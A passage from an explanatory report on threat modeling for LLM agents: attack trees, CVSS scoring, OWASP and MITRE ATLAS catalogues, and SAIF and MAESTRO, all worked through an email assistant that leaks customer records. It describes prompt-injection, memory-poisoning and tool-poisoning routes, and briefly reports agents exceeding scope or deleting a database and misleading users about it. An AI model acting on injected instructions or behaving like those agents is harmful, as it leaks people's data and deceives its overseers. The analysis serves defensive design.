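For the email assistant, the root is "a customer record leaves the company", meaning that the record reaches someone with no right to it. Shostack (2014), in his textbook chapter *Attack Trees*, allows the root to be either an attacker's goal or a bad outcome. A bad outcome, like this one, suits an agent system better because the assistant could also leak a record by mistake.

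The record leaves if four things happen in order:

1. Something leads the model to request the record. Any one of these is enough:
   - an outside sender asks for it in an email (flows 1 and 2);
   - the orchestrator retrieves a saved note that an earlier email planted (flow 4);
   - someone who has taken over an employee's account enters it as a task (flow 3);
   - the model misreads an honest question and picks the wrong customer.
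2. The tool gateway reads the record and returns it (flows 8 to 11).
3. The model puts the record into an email (flows 6 and 7).
4. The gateway passes the email to the mail service, which delivers it (flows 8, 12 and 13).

In Jhawar and colleagues' notation, this is SAND(OR(email, note, account, mistake), lookup, draft, send). It expands to four attacks, each ending with the same three steps.

A filter on incoming mail would address the first cause and perhaps the second, since the planted note began as an email. It would do nothing about the stolen account or the mistake. An outgoing mail check that compares the recipient with the customer whose record is in the message could stop all four.

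A control at a shared step may work better on some branches than on others. For example, the gateway could refuse a lookup requested by an outside sender, but it would allow the same lookup if the attacker had taken over the account of an employee who is permitted to read the record.

The tree also omits an attacker who steals the database key from the credential store and can then read records directly, without the model, the orchestrator or the gateway. Once the analyst adds this branch, no step is common to every route, and the check on outgoing mail no longer covers the whole tree. An analyst can show only that a step is common to the attacks someone has thought of. Schneier advises having a colleague extend the tree repeatedly, possibly over several months, and admits that an attack may still be missing. Shostack adds that nobody can know how many branches a node should have.

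Christian Schneider, a security consultant, warns in *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) that a vague root such as "attacker compromises the agent" leads to equally vague branches. He starts with a sentence that identifies the attacker, what they want and why. In his worked example, the attacker has written a malicious MCP server and wants a developer's coding assistant to hand over credentials, so that they can publish tampered code under the developer's name.

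That attack requires four things: the developer installs the server, malicious instructions reach the agent, the server can read stored credentials, and the agent can connect to an address the attacker controls. The instructions can be in the tool's description from the start, or the server's author can add them after the developer has approved the tool. Blocking the server's access to the credentials stops the attack in both cases.

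A defence node can also cover less of a step than it appears to. Schneider recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each tool's description, so that any later change to the description requires fresh approval. This catches a tool author who rewrites the description, but not one who changes what the tool does and leaves the description alone.

### Scoring a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, used attack–defence trees to compare defences for the medical assistant they had already analysed with STRIDE. The assistant answers patients and clinicians, looks up health records and calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. They drew one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them.

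They split most attacks into preconditions, P, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, V, which uses it. Each path is therefore SAND(P, V). They scored the steps with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. Version 3.1 measures how easy a flaw is to exploit as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it measures | Weights |
|---|---|---|
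| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special timing or conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

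A higher E means an easier attack. E reaches its maximum, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, when an attack works over the network and needs no special conditions, privileges or help.

An OR node takes the highest E among its children, because the attacker picks the easiest option. AND and SAND nodes take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack. This differs from Schneier's costs, where every extra step adds to the total.

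On the prompt-injection branch, the attacker first needs access to the channel that carries prompts to the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to get this access and estimate the effect of a control on each. They give every control a cost level from 1 (a small configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Way in | E before | Control | E after | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
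| Malware on a user's device | 3.89 | Tying sessions to approved devices | 1.62 | 3 |
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login | 1.23 | 3 |
| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role | 1.23 | 2 |
| Intercepted web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 | 2 |
| Stolen API key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 | 2 |

Any one of the five is enough, so E(P) is the highest of their values, 3.89. The execution step also scores 3.89, whether the attacker enters the malicious prompt directly or plants it in an outside source. The path score is therefore min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.

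The calculation includes impact only once, at the root of the attack tree. Interfering with medical procedures mainly damages integrity, so Nagaraja and Bahsi rate integrity at 0.56 and confidentiality and availability at zero. The impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 and classes as high.

Multi-factor login cuts E in its own row from 2.84 to 1.23, but the path stays at 3.89 because an attacker can still use malware on a user's device. Removing that route as well would lower E(P) only to 2.84, the score for the malicious authorised user. As with the safe and the bribe, a control on one alternative helps only until the next alternative becomes the easiest.

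Nagaraja and Bahsi then compared four combinations of controls.

| Scenario | E(P) | Execution step | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added controls | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| 1. Secure users' devices only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 2. Harden all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| 3. Add guardrails to the execution step only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
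| 4. Harden all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The guardrails in scenario 3 clean up incoming text, separate data from instructions with markers, and block phrases meant to override the developer's rules. On these numbers, a hospital that cannot change much of its infrastructure gets a better result from guardrails than from securing devices.

The cost column gives the range of cost levels among each scenario's controls, not their total. Scenario 2 therefore looks no more expensive than scenario 1, even though it includes scenario 1's control and five others.

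The best place to spend effort also depends on the branch. For attacks on the orchestrator, such as inserting an unauthorised task, execution controls alone reduced the path's score from 3.89 to 1.62. These controls included a list of permitted tasks and checks on task order. Hardening all the preconditions gave the same score at cost levels 3–4, compared with 2–4 for the execution controls.

### Where the scores mislead

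In scenario 2, the execution score falls to 2.22 even though the hospital has added no control to that step. The drop comes from a majority rule, under which the injection counts as low complexity if most of the ways in have low attack complexity, and as high complexity otherwise. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a tie as high and call this conservative, but high complexity lowers the score, so a tie makes the system look safer.

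Their own example has two ways in, both easy. When the defender hardens one, this creates a tie and the execution score falls from 2.84 to 1.62. But an attacker can still use the other, so the injection is exactly as easy as before.

The rule does not change the path scores of the four scenarios, but it can distort a similar choice of defences. Suppose the hospital adds only short-lived login sessions and malware detection on users' devices, both at cost level 2. Three of the five ways in now have high complexity, so the model gives a path score of 2.22. But neither control affects a malicious authorised user, whose route scores 2.84 for access and 3.89 for injection. The path score for that route is 2.84, so the final score should be 6.5 instead of 5.9. Calculating each route separately and taking the highest result would avoid the error.

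A more serious structural fault is that the branch makes all prompt injection depend on a compromised prompt channel. Indirect injection often doesn't require one. For example, an outside sender who emails the assistant is using the mail service as the company intended, without hijacking an account or intercepting a session.

Nagaraja and Bahsi borrowed their score for indirect injection from a flaw that contradicts the tree on this point. According to *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attackers could exploit a Gmail add-on for LangChain software with a crafted email. The text of the companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, also gives a different precondition, namely that the system uses outside resources without cleaning what they return.

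Correcting this changes which defence to choose. With the study's own weights, an ordinary malicious email scores 3.89 before any defences are added. Hardening all five entry points does not change that score, because the sender needs none of them. Guardrails lower it to 2.22, and guardrails with human approval to 1.62. Scenario 2, which ties for the best score in the study, would not protect the email assistant against its main threat.

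The borrowed scores are another weakness. Nagaraja and Bahsi had no data on attacks against their assistant, so they matched each step to a published flaw in other software and reused its score. This makes the numbers traceable, but some of the matches are loose. The score for a malicious clinician comes from a flaw in SAP's business software that allows a user to inject program code. The score for direct injection comes from a fault in an email-writing service. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024), anyone with access to the service can exploit the fault. The supplier disputes the LangChain flaw and blames users' own code.

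A single judgement can also change a score substantially. In the email assistant's case, the attack begins when an employee asks for help with the morning's mail. The score is 2.84 if the analyst counts this request as user interaction and 3.89 if the analyst regards it as routine, a difference as large as the whole benefit of scenario 1.

The study also assumes the effects of the controls. Attack complexity has only two values, so any one guardrail that moves it from low to high brings the execution step's score to 2.22, and further guardrails of that kind do not change the score. The study did not test whether markers that separate data from instructions make injection harder, and a language model has no firm boundary between the two. The markers look like excellent value because their cost level is 1 and the study assumes they work.

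Thirteen of the fifteen branches across the three trees have a final score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this partly to the coarse CVSS scale and recommend using the scores mainly to compare a path before and after a change. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to find which step limits a path, but the size of each improvement still depends on those untested assumptions.

The minimum rule also does not count a second line of defence. Adding human approval in scenario 4 leaves the path at 1.62 because gaining access is already that hard. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it keeps a team from adding two controls for the same reduction, though they still see approval as a safeguard for high-impact actions. Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step, in case one fails. If each of two independent controls stopped 90% of attacks, one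 alone would let through 10% and both together 1%. The minimum does not reflect this difference, so a team that relies only on the score may leave out the control it needs when another fails.

### What trees add to STRIDE and what they need from it

The healthcare study first used STRIDE to find threats, then built its attack trees from them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* explains that the list of threats was not enough because recording a threat against one component gives little information about how likely it is or what harm it eventually causes. Prompt injection, for example, could lead to a strange reply or a wrong diagnosis. The study rated it 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for impact on a path that ends in the misdiagnosis of a critical illness.

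Schneider makes a stronger criticism of STRIDE. He describes a review of an office assistant in which the mail intake, document retrieval, model and tool connections each pass, although an attack that uses all four would succeed. This can happen, but a lenient review is part of the cause. STRIDE per element does flag the email assistant's gateway. It does not connect that finding to the earlier step, where the model follows the attacker's instructions, or the later one, where the email goes out unchecked. The attack tree connects them and shows that all four routes through the assistant include the gateway and the outgoing mail.

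An attack tree depends on an accurate inventory of the system, because an analyst cannot draw a route through a component that nobody has listed. Hernan and colleagues' rule is that every data store needs someone who writes to it, but the email assistant's diagram shows no flow into the customer database. If customers can edit their own delivery notes, one of them could plant an instruction there, and the gateway would deliver it to the model during a routine lookup. A tree drawn from the present diagram would miss this branch, and the instruction would bypass a filter on incoming mail.

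Shostack puts the diagram first and suggests STRIDE as one way to check a finished tree for missing branches. He also warns that trees are hard to make. A team that studied threats to US elections collected a very large set of problems but failed to sort them into a tree together, so individuals had to do it.

Software can do some of this work. *ATAG* (2025) extends MulVAL, a program that generates attack graphs from logical facts and rules, to cover AI agents, and applies it to two multi-agent applications. An attack graph links events in the order they occur instead of breaking a goal into parts. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose trees because attack graphs usually need details such as known vulnerabilities and network access rules, which a team often lacks early in a design. Generating the routes automatically also still depends on a complete inventory. If nobody records that customers can write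 to the database, the program cannot derive the attack.

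## Lists of attack categories: OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Diagrams and attack trees depend on an analyst who already knows how large language models (LLMs) fail, and public catalogues of attacks can supply that knowledge. Three widely used catalogues cover agent systems: OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, its Top 10 for agentic applications, and MITRE ATLAS. All three group entries mainly by type of attack or risk, so a team might work through a whole catalogue without learning where to put a control.

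### OWASP's list for applications that use a language model

The current edition of the LLM list dates from 3 August 2026. According to OWASP (2026), it explains the risks, describes attack scenarios and mitigations, and maps the risks to other catalogues, including ATLAS.

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
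| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel nobody authorised, such as a log or the arguments of a tool call |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The system can take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong or manipulated |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A model, dataset or platform from outside is compromised, or differs from its description |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker corrupts data that the system learns from or retrieves |
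| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, degrades the service or lets someone copy the model |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a person, a workflow or another agent |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | An outsider extracts standing instructions, tool descriptions or other hidden text from the context window |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the similarity search that selects stored text for the model |
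| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Another component uses the model's output without checking it |

Earlier editions ranked the risks by a vote of practitioners. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells software for testing agents, OWASP's project has since collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. The new ranking gives this incident record a quarter of the weight and the vote three quarters.

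Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third because it ranked high in both the vote and the incident record. The gap between the two was widest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The project's leaders think its count is low because teams defend against it so heavily that few clean examples reach a public database.

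How people file incidents could also be part of the reason. Prompt injection is a cause, sensitive information disclosure is an outcome, and excessive agency is a condition that lets the cause produce the outcome. The email assistant's leak involves all three. If an analyst files the leak under its outcome, the count for prompt injection doesn't rise.

### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP divides its two lists by the model's role. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, and the agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memory and trigger further consequences. OWASP advises readers to use both lists because many incidents fall on the boundary between them.

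According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the agentic list, and a board that included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it. The post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives a named incident or exploit for six of the ten entries. The slide set *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example of every entry.

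| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email thread leads an assistant to send earlier emails and attachments to an outsider |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent told to "clean old items" deletes valid records and emails the data out |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a less privileged agent, which an attacker uses to expose private code |
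| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A code-hosting tool returns text that suggests further actions, and the agent performs them |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An agent reads a web page, runs the script it recommends and gives the attacker control of the computer |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Text planted in an assistant's long-term memory alters its answers weeks later |
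| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker registers a fake agent, and other agents send it privileged instructions |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false alarm leads a chain of security agents to shut down healthy systems |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An assistant states that a payment passed its checks, and an employee approves a fraud |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A coding agent deletes a company's production database and gives misleading answers about it |

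The example for ASI01, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, is almost the same failure as the email assistant's. Both begin with an email from a stranger and end with the system sending private data out.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, organises ATLAS around the course of an attack. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes its five kinds of entry:

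- A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as collecting data or getting it out.
- A technique is a method of reaching that goal.
- A sub-technique is a variation on a technique.
- A mitigation is a defensive measure against particular techniques.
- A case study describes an attack and maps it to tactics and techniques.

Version 5.1.0 of ATLAS, from November 2025, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates every month, so counts go out of date quickly. The research phase that ended with the April 2026 updates added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

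Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern agents. In autumn 2025, MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several that an attacker might use against the email assistant, such as finding out which tools an agent has, taking credentials from its configuration, collecting data through its tools and using a tool call to send data out.

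MITRE also grades techniques by maturity, which helps a team distinguish attacks that criminals have used from those that only researchers have shown. For example, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a page in PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of the ATLAS data, describes manipulating the text an agent's model receives, for instance by getting the model to save an instruction to memory. The page lists the tactic as persistence, meaning that the attacker wants a lasting effect, and the maturity as "demonstrated". It links to one mitigation.

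### The email assistant in all three catalogues

The email assistant's leak has three main events, and the table shows one reasonable way to match them to the catalogues.

| Event | OWASP LLM list | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS technique and tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the outsider's instruction | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection (execution) |
| The gateway fetches the record | Excessive Agency; Improper Output Handling | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation (execution); Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (collection) |
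| The gateway sends the record out | Sensitive Information Disclosure; Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (exfiltration) |

Eleven entries match: four from the LLM list, three from the agentic list and four from ATLAS. A team that consulted any of the three catalogues would have had good warning of this leak.

ATLAS also puts the attacker's steps in order, which neither OWASP list does. The attacker gets the model to act, collects the data and then exfiltrates it. This sequence is more useful than a set of labels to someone investigating an incident or deciding which events to look for in a log.

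However, the sequence does not show which component should have refused, because the technique names use "AI agent" to cover the orchestrator, the model and the tool gateway together.

Two assistants could therefore have the same ATLAS sequence and need different repairs. If the gateway never checks who may see a record, the company has to add that check. If the gateway does check but takes the customer's name from the model's output, an injected instruction can make that name wrong. The company then has to make the orchestrator pass the sender's identity to the gateway separately from the model's output.

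MITRE's analysts have used ATLAS to look for good places to intervene. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that they mapped incidents involving the agent OpenClaw to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Each chokepoint is a step in the attack, so a defender still has to work out which component performs it.

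### The case against sorting by category

The main complaint about these catalogues is that a team can learn about a threat from a category and still not know what to change. This can happen in three ways.

One category can include risks in several components. Respan's account of OWASP's prompt injection entry lists retrieved documents, tool results, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning and stored memory as routes for an injection. In the email assistant, an injected line could arrive through the mail service, the memory store or a delivery note in the customer database. If the company says it has dealt with prompt injection, it might have dealt with only one of these routes.

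Several categories can also apply to one component. Of the eleven entries that match the leak, eight describe something that happens at the tool gateway. An engineer responsible for the gateway would have to search all three catalogues to find them.

Finally, one missing check can appear as several findings. A permission check at the gateway would have prevented both the lookup and the email, but a consultant who reported each matching entry separately could give the company eight findings for its absence. The company might then assign them to different teams, or fix the easiest few and record good progress while the gateway still lacked the check.

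Both organisations have also dropped a category named after a component. OWASP's 2023 list included Insecure Plugin Design, plugins being an early form of tool. As Respan notes, OWASP later split that entry's contents between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. MITRE renamed its technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name fits cases like the email assistant better, since nobody compromises a tool there, but it now describes the attacker's action instead of the part of the system at fault.

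### Which component each mitigation would change

Each catalogue recommends mitigations as well as naming categories. If a team can use those mitigations to find the right components, the complaint is much weaker. Prompt injection and excessive agency are good tests of this because both contribute to the email assistant's leak.

In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, OWASP recommended seven measures against prompt injection. The table applies them to the email assistant.

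| Measure | What would change in the assistant | Would it stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the model's behaviour through its instructions | The standing instructions that the orchestrator sends | Not reliably, because the email can contradict them |
| Define output formats and check them with ordinary code | The orchestrator, where it reads the model's reply | No, because the harmful tool calls are correctly formed |
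| Filter input and output | The orchestrator for incoming mail, and the gateway for outgoing mail | Perhaps on the way in; yes on the way out if the filter compares the recipient with the record |
| Limit privileges | The credential store and the gateway | Only if the limit changes with each email |
| Require human approval for risky actions | A new approver between the gateway and the mail service | Yes, if the approver notices the wrong record |
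| Separate and label outside content | The orchestrator, where it builds the context window | Not reliably, because the model still reads everything as one text |
| Test with simulated attacks | No component | Not by itself, though it could reveal the fault |

These measures affect the orchestrator, the gateway, the credential store and a human approver, a role the system does not yet have. A company could adopt three of them (constraining instructions, checking formats and labelling outside content) by changing only the orchestrator. It would then have followed nearly half of OWASP's advice, but the gateway would still send any customer's record to anyone.

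The advice to limit privileges is sound but incomplete. The assistant may need the records of a hundred customers in one morning, so the company can't just give it credentials for fewer records. For each email, the gateway has to limit access to the record of the customer who wrote it.

In Respan's summary, OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The email assistant needs every function it has, but its all-purpose database key is an excessive permission, and sending emails without approval is excessive autonomy.

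The recommended mitigations mostly concern the tool gateway and the parts next to it. According to Respan, credentials belong in trusted code with the least privilege needed for each operation, and privileged calls should pass through a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules. The engine should check each call's intent and arguments when the call is executed. For the agentic list's entry on tool misuse, Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* similarly recommends checking a tool's arguments before execution and enforcing authorisation independently of the agent's reasoning.

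The difference comes from how OWASP defines the two categories. It defines excessive agency by the damaging action the system allows, whatever caused the model to misbehave, and in an agent system those actions go through the gateway. It defines prompt injection by the effect of input on the model, and input can come from almost anywhere. A team that starts with excessive agency, which all three methods in the German company case study overlooked, is therefore much more likely to find the missing check.

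Even good advice about the gateway can omit a change that the diagram shows is needed elsewhere. To refuse the lookup, a policy engine needs data showing that the request came from an outside sender. The only flow from the orchestrator to the gateway (flow 8) carries tool calls, with no record of whose email led to them. The company would have to change the orchestrator before the new check could work.

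### A review that re-sorted 39 papers

Research on defences has a similar problem with categories. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on what happens when a coding agent's decisions reach the operating system, files, network and tools. It first sorts the papers into 17 categories by main subject or mechanism, such as isolation, access control or network control. It then regroups the categories by the underlying defect each one addresses, and finds four recurring root causes.

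| Root cause | Example from the review | Categories that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing separates untrusted content from instructions | An agent cannot distinguish a tool's honest description from a malicious instruction inside it | 5 |
| The system checks something once and trusts it forever | A permission granted for one subtask remains valid after the subtask ends | 5 |
| A rule establishes that an action is permitted, but not that anyone wants it now | Claude Code took unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of runs after researchers removed a statement of the authorised scope, compared with 0.0% before | 6 |
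| Researchers test defences only against attacks they made up | An automated test of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands found 69.0% to 98.6% fragile, depending on the type of bypass | 4 |

The last column adds up to 20 because six of the 17 categories address two root causes, eight address one and three address none. Elsewhere in the paper, Rashidi refers to nine categories with more than one root cause, but his table shows only six, and that count includes secondary contributions as well as primary ones. Counting only primary contributions, two categories address two root causes, ten address one and five address none.

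The root cause about made-up attacks also differs from the others because it is a fault in how researchers evaluate defences, not in the agent systems. Without it, five categories address two root causes, six address one and six address none.

So the overlap between categories is moderate, and most categories do not combine several defects. Defects that appear under several headings are better evidence for the complaint. Rashidi's clearest example involves two groups of papers that never cite each other. One group studies agents that check a file or web page and then act on it after it has changed. The other includes papers on attacks in which an agent approves a tool's description once and trusts it on every later call. In both cases the agent relies on an old check, so checking again immediately before use could help.

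This evidence applies to the OWASP lists and ATLAS only by analogy, because Rashidi sorted research papers, not attacks. He put each paper in a single category, eight categories contain only one paper, and he presents the root causes as his own interpretation. The root causes are not components either. "Checked once and trusted forever" can describe a permission, a file or an installed tool, so an engineer who knows the root cause still has to find every place in the system where it occurs.

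### What the lists do well

A shared vocabulary lets people in different organisations discuss the same attack. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. A diagram can't replace this vocabulary, because one company may call a component a "dispatcher" while another calls it a "runtime", and an outsider may not know either system.

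Common categories also make it possible to count incidents across unrelated systems. OWASP needed them to compare practitioners' opinions with 6,639 incidents, and the comparison suggests that practitioners underrate misinformation. But comparisons over time need care because the identifiers change. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption now, so a security questionnaire that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous.

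An analyst can also use the lists to find things that a diagram omits. The email assistant's diagram leaves out the screen where the employee reads results. After reading the agentic list's entry on human-agent trust, an analyst would ask what happens when the assistant tells the employee something false, and would add the screen. The supply chain entry covers the company that supplies the model, which the diagram also leaves out. An analyst who associates denial of service with crashes might overlook the cost problem described in the unbounded consumption entry. An outsider can send thousands of emails almost for free, while the employer pays for the model to read each one.

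A team can use a list to check its coverage if it does more than tick off the entries. Respan suggests working through the LLM list and naming the feature of the application that makes each risk reachable, such as the memory store for prompt injection or the tool descriptions for excessive agency. If no feature matches, either the risk does not apply or the team has missed part of its system. This gives the team a set of places to examine, and it takes little extra work if the team already has a diagram.

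Ticking off entries on a list can be misleading even when it is done honestly. MITRE's *Blog Posts* includes a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, based on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The study found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in implementation. The same could happen with the email assistant if the company filtered incoming mail and marked prompt injection as covered, but left the route through the customer database open.

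### How far the objection holds for each catalogue

The objection is strongest against ATLAS, because its techniques describe what an attacker does, and an attacker doesn't need to know which component failed to stop the attack. Its mitigations are more specific. PromptRiskDB's *Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration* describes one, applying role-based controls and least privilege to an agent's permissions, and links it to seven techniques. For the email assistant, this mitigation applies directly to the database key.

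But the links from techniques to mitigations have gaps. AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in which an attacker alters a tool that an agent already uses, has a maturity of "realized", meaning attackers have used it in practice. Yet PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* shows no linked mitigation. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the things they affect, such as files and processes. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* page in D3FEND has no such connections yet, and MITRE invites readers to contribute them. MITRE updates ATLAS monthly, so some of these gaps may close soon.

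The objection's strength varies across the entries in OWASP's LLM list. It holds for prompt injection, where a team can follow much of the advice and still leave the dangerous component unchanged. It mostly fails for excessive agency. It is also weak for improper output handling, which concerns the point where another component receives the model's output. The same is true of vector and embedding weaknesses, where Respan places the effective controls at the retrieval step.

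OWASP itself is moving towards controls on what an agent can do. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend its guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs. In the same announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, argued for assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and setting enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

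The agentic list comes closest to locating risks by component. Six of its ten entries identify a part of the architecture or something that part handles: tools, credentials, outside components, code execution, memory and messages between agents. Sotiropoulos also groups the preventive measures by inputs, tools, credentials, memory and supply chain, which is nearly a list of components.

Even so, the component that contains a weakness may not be the one that can best stop the harm. Suppose an outsider's email leads the assistant to save a malicious note, and a week later the note causes a leak. This falls under memory poisoning in the agentic list, which suggests protecting the memory store. The company could check the note when the orchestrator saves it (flow 5) or retrieves it (flow 4), but both checks require software to recognise a malicious sentence. The gateway could instead compare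 the outgoing email's recipient with the customer whose record the email contains, which doesn't depend on detecting the note.

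## Risk maps organised by component or layer

Several frameworks assign each risk to a place in the system, which should help a team find both the weak component and the component that can best stop the harm. The frameworks differ in how precisely they define a place, and some show where a weakness occurs but not where to put the control for it.

### Google's SAIF risk map

The *SAIF Risk Map* from Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) covers 15 risks. For each, it identifies the components that introduce the risk, those where people or systems can encounter it, and those where an organisation can mitigate it. These can be far apart. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker may corrupt the data before anyone collects it, users may notice only when the finished model gives wrong answers, and the main defences are data cleaning and access controls early in development.

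Google's *SAIF risk map components* groups the components into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The model area includes input handling and output handling, which filter what enters and leaves the model. Much of the rest concerns training and storing a model, so a company that rents one for its email assistant would use only part of the map.

Google's *Focus on Agents* extends the map to agent systems and divides them into four parts:

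- Application and perception collects instructions and context, and has to separate the user's commands from untrusted text.
- The reasoning core is the model, or models, that plans the next actions.
- Orchestration covers memory, tools, retrieved content and any auxiliary models. Google uses the word for the services an agent draws on, not for the program that runs the loop.
- Response rendering displays the output, and can leak data if the application does not clean it first.

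The extension covers two risks, sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions. A rogue action is any unintended action, such as emailing the wrong "Mike". Google pairs these risks with three controls: user approval, limited permissions and logging. It advises that an agent's permissions should change with the request and with trusted information about its context. The email assistant would then have access only to the record of the customer whose email it is answering.

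The extension also fills a gap in the original map, which places sensitive data disclosure in the model and recommends filtering the model's output, testing the model and cleaning its training data. The assistant's leaked record was never in the training data. Google's extension adds data from connected systems and describes how an agent can leak it by writing an email. However, it labels each control only with the kind of organisation that can implement it. The company would learn that it, not the model supplier, is responsible for limiting permissions, but it would still have to work out which program to change.

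The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is continuing work on the risk map.

### MAESTRO and GovTech's framework

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) considers STRIDE a good starting point but says it omits attacks on machine learning and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents.

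A later guide, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, turns the layers into a ten-phase procedure. An analyst lists every component and assigns it to a layer, then studies the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of valuable data. Only then does the analyst look for threats, first within each layer and then across layers. The remaining phases cover mitigations, source code, leftover risk and documentation. Here is one way to assign the email assistant's nine elements:

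| Layer | Examples in the guide | Parts of the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation model | Models and the interfaces to them | Model |
| 2. Data operations | Document stores, retrieval, prompt templates | Memory, customer database |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Agent runtime, tool definitions, workflow logic | Orchestrator, tool gateway |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | Computing, networks, messaging | Mail service |
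| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, dashboards, screens for human approval | None |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access control, secrets management, policy engines | Credential store |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Human users, other agents, outside services | Outside sender, employee |

The fifth row is empty because the assistant has no log and no human approver. An analyst who fills in this table will notice both gaps without first thinking of an attack.

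The guide also lists seven attack patterns that cross layers. One is the confused deputy with excessive agency, which involves layers 3, 6 and 7. This is close to the assistant's failure, in which an outsider (layer 7) goes through the gateway (layer 3) to use a key from the credential store (layer 6).

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, starts from components and capabilities in its Agentic Risk and Capability framework. A capability is something the system can do, whichever component does it. The email assistant can read any customer's record and can write to anyone outside the company. Listing these capabilities together makes the leak fairly obvious, but the analyst still needs a diagram to find where in the system they meet.

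### Three research classifications

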